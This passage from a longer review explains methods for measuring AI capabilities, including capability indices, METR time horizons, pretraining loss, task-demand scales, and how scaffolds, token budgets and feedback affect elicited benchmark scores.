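Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities had grown along a straight line over time, although the calculation used no dates. This is some evidence that the scale is sensible, but the straight line also depends partly on the formula, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

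### Whether progress sped up with Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its own version of the index, the AECI, to judge whether progress had accelerated with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, a report on its tests, Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were internal, so the values are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

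Anthropic kept only the models that beat its previous best score. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace of improvement had not changed. Anthropic tried three dates for the break and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide because very few models came after the break, so the estimate for Mythos Preview largely determines the later slope. That estimate was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, as the item above is for a model at 5 or 8. Anthropic measured part of the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This captures the effect of dropping some of its benchmarks, but not the effect of its original choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic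 later placed Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview, within about a point of the old trend line.

Even an accurate measurement of a bend in a capability trend doesn't establish its cause. Anthropic examined whether AI assistance had doubled the pace of its research and concluded that it had not. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledges that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. Its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the model could not have sped up its own development. Anthropic estimated that this productivity gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also depends on computing power.

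In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public index, the rate of improvement roughly doubled once for each company, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Both speedups might have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The index can't be used to choose between these explanations, since all of them predict the same bend.

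A single number also does not show which abilities improved. Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids arbitrary units by measuring the difficulty of a task in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. If h is this horizon and t is the length of a particular task, METR assumes that the probability of success is

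P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the item response formula without the guessing term, with the logarithm of h as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty. Each model has its own slope β, whereas in item response theory each item has its own. METR times people doing the tasks or estimates how long they would take, so it doesn't have to infer difficulty from the models' answers.

According to the formula, the odds of success, P/(1 − P), are (h/t)^β. Solving for t gives the length of task at which a model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

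t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 4 × (1/0.8 − 1) = 1 hour, and a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. If β were 0.5, its success rate would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

In January 2026, METR published a note on common misreadings of time horizons. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models usually finish much faster, so the horizon isn't how long a model can work alone. The model also fails half of the four-hour tasks and some of the shorter ones, so people can't hand over every task shorter than four hours. The estimates are imprecise too. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

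The tasks mostly involve software and research, and the results don't carry over to other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. On a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow the hours a job takes an engineer. METR has no explanation for this.

The 80% horizon does not measure reliability separately. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, improvement on very long tasks can flatten it and shorten a model's 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

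METR is more confident about the long-run trend, which it estimated as a doubling of the horizon every six to seven months. The horizons it has measured range from seconds to hours, so a factor-of-two error in one model's horizon hardly changes the slope.

#### Running out of long tasks

A second note, from March 2026, covers what happens when models' horizons approach the length of METR's longest tasks. METR had about 230 tasks at that point, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. Few tasks were long enough that it usually failed them, so its estimated horizon depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

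METR demonstrated this by editing the record so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Under the formula, a failure on a very easy task is extremely unlikely, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallow. The curve then also falls slowly for long tasks, where there is hardly any data to correct it. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, raising β from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

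Choosing different tasks had a similar effect. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine learning research tasks on which the model did very well, and there was no sign that it had memorised them.

The human times are also noisy. Most single attempts by a person fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks it lists as longest, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. METR thinks correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but is very uncertain. Reasonable changes to the analysis mostly gave horizons within the published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

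Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to learn more from easy ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers took tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved, and kept only the new models' correct solutions. A language model compared pairs of solutions, one from a new model and one from an earlier model, and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these judgments to predict how able the new models would prove on harder tasks. The squared error of their predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one.

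The method was much less reliable in some other periods. When the reference models were from late 2024, the judges underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so an evaluator who relied on the method would have missed the kind of jump in capability that matters most.

### Pretraining loss

Another way to avoid running out of tasks is to measure how well a model predicts the next token, the task it was pre-trained on. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the values of −ln(p) are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which here is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

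In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He argued that most modern AI methods use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Under his proposal, developers could agree on limits based partly on loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

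Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Measuring a model's loss on text gives precise results, because every token is a new trial, and nobody has to write or grade tasks. But people rarely care about text prediction for its own sake, and they can't infer other abilities from the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's graph shows similar values for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 came almost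 three years later and was far more capable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but considers it inadequate as the basis for a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces some of the values he compared:

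| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index values are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower index value than o1 or o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly the same loss, but their index values are 130, 133 and 140.

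Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from later reinforcement learning. He also argues that developers could change the loss by organising training or formatting the test differently, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. According to oaoage, he also says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared with each other, only their slopes, because each company measures loss on its own code.

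Ivanov quantified the main objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026). He predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) didn't need better pre-training. The result hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's choice of code seems less important. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on loss gave their developers a reason to put all their effort elsewhere.

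These comparisons favour the index because they take it as the standard. Benchmarks consist largely of automatically graded tasks like those that developers use in reinforcement learning. Some of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 may therefore reflect skills that help with benchmark-like problems but carry over poorly to other work. This is unlikely to explain all 22 points, since the abilities involved, such as mathematics and programming, are useful in themselves.

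### Estimating several abilities from the demands of tasks

An index, a horizon and a loss each summarize a model's capability in one or two numbers, which do little to explain why the model failed at a particular task. Other researchers start from what each task requires.

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues describe an agent looking for a reward that has disappeared behind one of three walls in a simulated three-dimensional arena. To get the reward, the agent must understand that it still exists when it is out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. The agent must also remember which wall the reward is behind and find its way there over ramps. If the agent fails, it could lack any of the three abilities. But if the same agent does well on hard memory tasks and hard navigation tasks, it probably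 lacks object permanence.

A hypothetical example shows how much the other tasks help. Suppose the agent has each ability with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. It succeeds on 95% of tasks when it has all the necessary abilities, and on 5% otherwise. Failing the task with the walls raises the probability that it lacks object permanence only from 0.50 to 0.57, because it might have failed for lack of memory or navigation instead. If it has also succeeded on one task that requires only memory and one that requires only navigation, the probability rises to 0.87. An evaluator can then predict that the agent will fail other tasks that depend on object permanence.

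Real abilities come in degrees, so Burden and colleagues use a "measurement layout", a set of equations that links the features of each task to the abilities it requires. They applied one to 68 agents that had entered a competition to find rewards in such arenas. The task features were the reward's size, distance and position. The unknowns for each agent were its navigation ability, its eyesight, any preference for left or right, and random error. The layout multiplies the chances of success at seeing and at navigating, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from navigating well. Software searched for the values that best explained each agent's results on 69 tasks. Agents with middling scores could differ noticeably in these values.

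This approach needs only one agent's results. In item response theory, by contrast, abilities and difficulties are relative to the models tested, so adding new models can change the estimates for old ones. But this approach requires someone to write the equations. If navigating the arena also required an ability that the researchers hadn't thought of, a lack of it would be mistaken for poor navigation or random error.

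#### Eighteen scales

The same problem grows when the tasks are as varied as those people give to language models, because an expert would have to analyse every one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model analyse the tasks using written rubrics. Each rubric describes a scale of demand from 0 (none) to 5 and above. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that a model has seen something similar in training) and volume (how much there is to do). For example, ten easy additions marked as a single question have a high volume but demand no more skill than one addition.

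For example, a well-known test of theory of mind asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This question may get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales and named the collection ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. They then gave the questions to 15 language models, plotted how each model's success rate changed with the level of demand on each scale, and read an ability level off the curve.

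Because abilities and demands share a scale, evaluators can compare them directly. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because the task demands level 4 on the second ability and the model is only at level 2. Lowering the task's other demands wouldn't help.

The profiles also suggest where improvements come from. In the model families tested, knowledge levels depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect, but also at understanding other minds.

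### Prediction, explanation and validity

The methods differ in what they are good for:

| Method | Does it predict results on new tasks? | Does it explain failures? | Does it measure what it names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | On average, for tasks like the benchmarks | No | Only as far as the benchmarks are representative |
| Time horizon | Roughly, for software and research tasks | Only by length | Human time is an imperfect stand-in for difficulty |
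| Pretraining loss | For base models, before reinforcement learning | No | Yes for text prediction, only partly for capability |
| Triangulation | Yes, if the equations are right | Yes, if the equations are right | Depends on the researcher's analysis of the task |
| Demand scales | Yes, including new benchmarks | Yes, by the demand a model can't meet | Raters agree on the demands, which is not quite the same |

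The entries on prediction for the demand scales are based on a direct test. DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on a well-known set of competition problems, but using that average as a forecast gives the easiest problem the same chance of success as the hardest. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a simple program to predict success on each question from its 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Its predictions were better than those of two alternatives based on the question's text, a method that used a numerical summary of the text and a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks excluded from training. The demands therefore probably reflect something general about the questions, since the quirks of one benchmark would not have helped on another.

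A measure can predict performance well without measuring the ability it is named after. A "mathematics" score, for example, could predict results on new mathematics problems because it tracks how large a model is, and larger models do better at nearly everything. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks have poor construct validity. Some lack questions at certain levels of the ability they are supposed to test, and many also require other abilities. These faults carry over to any index built from the benchmarks, although combining many benchmarks with different faults should cancel some of them out.

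Kearns's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made public in February 2026, compares two existing ways to extract capabilities from benchmark scores and proposes a third. Factor analysis, described in the previous section, leaves out model size, and Kearns finds that its dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. The other approach, observational scaling laws, extracts principal components from the scores and uses them to predict performance on further tasks. It does not account for measurement error, so it fits quirks of the particular benchmarks, and its main component also mostly reflects size.

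In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, an AI model's size influences its capabilities, which then influence its scores, with some error. The structured capabilities model fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than factor analysis did, after Kearns allowed for the complexity of each statistical model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling laws did.

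Removing the effect of size makes the differences between capabilities easier to see, though a general ability that comes from size can still be real. The method also requires knowing each model's size, which developers of the leading commercial models usually keep secret.

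## Elicitation without changing the model's weights

Evaluators can often raise a model's score considerably without training it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it reaches with better elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an example from Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The gap was 29 percentage points.

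### How the methods work

The oldest method is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model the task and the form the answer should take. In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, the step-by-step method that helped models add large numbers. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it with other methods from that period, including self-consistency, where the tester samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. If a model gives the right number in four runs out of ten and a different wrong number in each of the other six, this method picks the right one. Chain-of-thought prompting matters less now that reasoning models work step by step by default.

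Tools take over work that a model does unreliably or can't do at all. For example, a program can do arithmetic, and a search engine can supply facts that were not in the training data.

A scaffold lets the model use such tools repeatedly. In the simplest common design, called ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and continues from there. Before each action, METR's more elaborate Triframe scaffold makes one call to the model for strategic advice, several to propose actions, and more to rate the proposals. It carries out only the highest-rated action, which may catch a mistake before it does any damage.

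The token budget limits how long the model can work on a task. A larger budget gives it more opportunity to find its own errors or abandon an approach that isn't working. But a long task can fill the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Context compaction lets the work continue by replacing the earlier part of the record with a summary that the model writes, though the summary may leave out something the model needs later.

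### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Sampling is partly random, so a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Testers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If they have run n attempts and c were correct, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of these contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

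Calculating the chance of at least one success in five attempts directly from the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. For an observed rate of 0.2, this calculation is 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. The observed rate can be above or below the true rate, and because the calculated chance rises more slowly at higher rates, an overestimate of the rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

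The weakness of pass@k is that it gives full credit for one success, however many other attempts fail. On questions with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good tests can, as can a hacker who sees whether an attack worked, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses can't.

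### The AI Security Institute's study of larger budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of what larger compute budgets add. They combined three simple methods: more tokens, context compaction and repeated submissions. Their main experiment covered three generations of models from both Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4).

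The researchers used five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, and FrontierMath tests hard mathematics. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a language model grades against criteria written by doctors. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, but they removed the multiple-choice ones.

All the models ran in the same ReAct-style scaffold, with five runs per task in each of two feedback conditions. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In the condition without feedback, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the condition with feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct, or gave a partial score on HealthBench, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. To avoid endless loops, a second language model stopped any run that produced essentially the same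 answer three times in a row.

The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from what published evaluations usually allow to what the study allowed. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, adjusts for some budgets growing much more than others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Study's token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
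|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The models gained little on Terminal-Bench, but their budget there grew by only 37%. Relative to that increase, they improved almost as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because each task is worth 8 points, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

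McFadyen and colleagues also drew on earlier tests of hacking ability, which had always included feedback. On 71 short challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Last Ones, a longer exercise, simulates a 32-step cyberattack. Two of the five models tested on it levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Claude Mythos Preview probably had little room to improve because it already completed most of the steps. A levelling-off in performance therefore doesn't show by itself that a model lacks an ability.

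#### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues investigated why, using the five main benchmarks and the short hacking challenges. They defined a model's reach as the share of tasks it solved in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency was the number of output tokens it needed for a solution, and reliability was how often it solved the tasks within its reach.

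Reach grew with each generation on all six benchmarks, reliability grew on all but HealthBench, and efficiency improved on only four. Newer models have therefore improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less by needing fewer tokens. Testers who keep using a small token budget will miss some of this progress, because the hardest tasks tend to take the most tokens.

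#### One long run or ten short ones

Testers can also spend the same number of tokens on several shorter runs. Splitting the full budget into ten runs raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Short runs are enough for questions that a model can answer quickly, but a long calculation may not fit into a tenth of the budget.

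### Whether "wrong, try again" reveals an ability

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

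Feedback adds information. On a question with four options, three "wrong" responses leave only the correct answer. On an open question, however, each "wrong" rules out only one of countless possible answers, so a model with no knowledge of the subject would hardly benefit. If a model names the right chemical compound on its fifth attempt, it had enough knowledge to put that compound among its first few candidates, and the feedback added only that the first four were wrong.

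In both of the study's conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so feedback could not raise scores by helping the model choose which answer to keep. It could, however, keep the model searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model repeated itself. With feedback, 46% ended that way, and about half ended with a correct answer.

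The same rule somewhat inflates even the scores from runs without feedback, because a user normally needs one final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in these runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Whether success after feedback should count depends on the claim. It should count if the claim is that a model can repair software with a test suite at hand, because the tests would provide the same feedback in practice. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where a program or proof checker can judge the answer. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, but users are least likely to have it there, because people who ask a model expert questions rarely have the answers.

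### How much the scaffold matters

Starace tested the effect of scaffolds on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiment covered five models and 139 questions, with up to three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model first wrote a plan without tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

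On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus gained about equally from both.

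Results from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, are cleaner evidence that structure affects performance. With the same tools, it scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to write a plan first, and clearly higher with the planner, actor and rater.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, with the faulty runs left out, Opus depended on it most. But GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points, so capability alone doesn't determine how much the scaffold matters. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, and the differences might be smaller with it on.

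METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that changing scaffolds had little effect. Claude Code and Codex are the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI have built around their own models. METR compared Claude Code with the ReAct scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with the Triframe scaffold for GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

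The web essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the progress people noticed in practice came from products like Claude Code rather than from better models, and that METR's measurements miss this progress. METR's comparison is evidence against this for tasks that a model does alone, but it is less informative about ordinary use, in which a programmer checks and redirects the work. METR points out that companies designed these products mainly for such use. In its tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present.

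Public leaderboards show larger differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that on the SWE-bench leaderboard, the same model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by a median of 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 34% and 63% of the tasks. But when teams later resubmitted the same model and scaffold, the results still differed by a median of 5.4 points. Chance can matter more in small tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold altered a model's result by up to 4 out of 15 tasks, while just repeating one test raised its result from 11 tasks to 13.

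A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but that the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The model must therefore have solved 6 tasks in each scaffold that it did not solve in the other, and 38 of the 39 in at least one. Some of the 12 differences may be luck, but neither score alone gives a good idea of what the model could solve.

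A poor scaffold can evidently make a model perform much worse, but METR's results suggest that switching between competent scaffolds often changes performance much less.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

If a better scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, testers could still trust the order of the models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that order is easier to predict than scores. The study used data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to test whether an agent's results on a subset of tasks predict its result on the whole benchmark. For agents whose scaffolds had played no part in choosing the tasks, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% in the easiest test. They still put about 90% of pairs of these agents in the right order.

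These were rankings of agents, scaffolds included. They don't show that the models would keep their order if they all moved to another scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined that question on 22 benchmarks. They separated lasting differences between models from differences that arise because some models suit some scaffolds better. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

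R = V / (V + W/s)

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, W is the variance due to the match between model and scaffold, and s is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it includes. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.8.

Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete agents were very reliable, scoring between 0.94 and 0.99 on this scale. For the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and unlimited further tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. These estimates are rough because many of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. Still, a leaderboard that tests each model in a single scaffold may be a poor guide to which model is more capable, though it may still help buyers choose between products.

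### Whose ability a scaffolded score measures

The methods so far mostly help a model do its own work. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues showed how much of the work a scaffold can do instead. They had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, on four theory-of-mind benchmarks. The strong model, or builder, saw the answers to 195 sample questions and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then tested the final scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

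Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49%. Across 57 scaffolds, the average was 76%, and the best reached 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 62% without a scaffold. It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5.4-mini had a strong hidden ability to reason about other minds, but many scaffolds answered questions with ordinary code, without consulting the model at all. These four runs show the range:

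| Builder | Questions answered by code or fixed rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 10% | 66% |

The 88% in the first row is evidence about Opus, which wrote the rules, and about how predictable the questions are, but not about GPT-5.4-mini. On the BigToM benchmark, the wording often reveals whether a character saw something change, and code answered about 94% of the questions. The last row is better evidence of elicitation, because GPT-5.4-mini contributed to most of the answers and the score was still 17 points above its unaided average. However, some of that gain may come from instructions that told it how to solve the problems.

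Qian and colleagues interpret the gains as recovered competence, partly because scaffolds helped most where the unaided model had the most room to improve (r = 0.75). This correlation is weak evidence, because a program that ignored the model and always scored 90% would produce the same pattern without recovering any competence. It would add 50 points to a model that started at 40% and 10 points to one that started at 80%.

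GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which raised its score by 17 to 22 points. No stronger model contributed here, so the improvement reflects GPT-5.4-mini's own ability. But that may be an ability to write rules from examples with known answers, rather than to work out what a character believes.

Replacing the model with a program that answers at random, a control like those described earlier, would measure the model's contribution. If the score stays at 88%, the model contributed nothing. If the score falls to the level of guessing, the scaffold depends on the model's answers, though it may still have made the questions easier.

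### How far published results lag behind

Readers of published studies often can't tell how well the researchers elicited a model's abilities. In the audit described earlier, Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18.4% gave the date of testing. They use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the systems that papers test and the systems readers think the papers are about. They measure this gap by comparing the tested model with the best one then available, so the measure reflects an outdated choice of model rather than poor elicitation of the same one. Across 12,668 papers, the measured gap grew by about 4 index points a year.

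Poor elicitation can add to the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine choices, such as the model's tier, the reasoning setting and the tools. If each choice preserved 90% of the best achievable performance, and the losses were independent, only 39% would remain (0.9^9). Real losses are not independent, since a larger token budget may make up for a simple scaffold. The calculation shows how small losses could compound, but not how much performance is lost in a typical paper.

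### Whether reinforcement learning has narrowed the gap

Testers of GPT-3 often had to search for a prompt that worked. Since then, reinforcement learning has trained models to do by default much of what testers once had to prompt them to do. Some researchers conclude that the elicitation gap has narrowed, or at least not grown. They expect such training to bring out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task covered in training, at the token budgets used there. For messier work, they suggest assuming, as a rough upper limit, that a well-elicited model would do as well as it does on the tasks it trained on. They allow that models given enormous budgets might achieve what models in ordinary use will achieve 6 to 12 months later, but at a much higher cost.

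Other researchers think a large gap remains, especially on work that is hard to check automatically, such as running a small business. Developers have put less effort into training and scaffolds for such work than for programming. Evaluators also have limited time with a model, but if its weights are public, outsiders can spend years finding better ways to use it. The proposed upper limit doesn't solve this problem, because a future method might raise performance on the training tasks too.

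Newer models may gain less than older ones from parallel attempts but more from a larger budget. In the AI Security Institute's study, newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five main benchmarks, which suggests that they already get more out of a single run. METR failed to improve results with specialised scaffolds, which is also consistent with elicitation having less to add. But on FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew.

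A more direct test would be to run the leading models of a year ago with today's best prompts, scaffolds and budgets. If the old models scored close to current ones, evaluators at the time must have missed much of what those models could do. If the old models still scored far lower, better elicitation would explain little of the year's progress, though they might still have abilities that today's methods don't bring out.

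## Elicitation by training, and whether it reveals or teaches

A model that fails a task under every prompt and scaffold may still succeed after further training. But the new score measures the trained model, and testers often want to know about the original. The original's failures were misleading if training revealed an ability it already had, but accurate if training taught it a new one.

Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it affects how dangerous a model is. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent ability with very little data. Teaching a new ability takes more information, so the barrier is higher and more predictable. The two cases can look the same from outside, because a model with the latent ability and one without it may start at the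 same score and both improve with more data.

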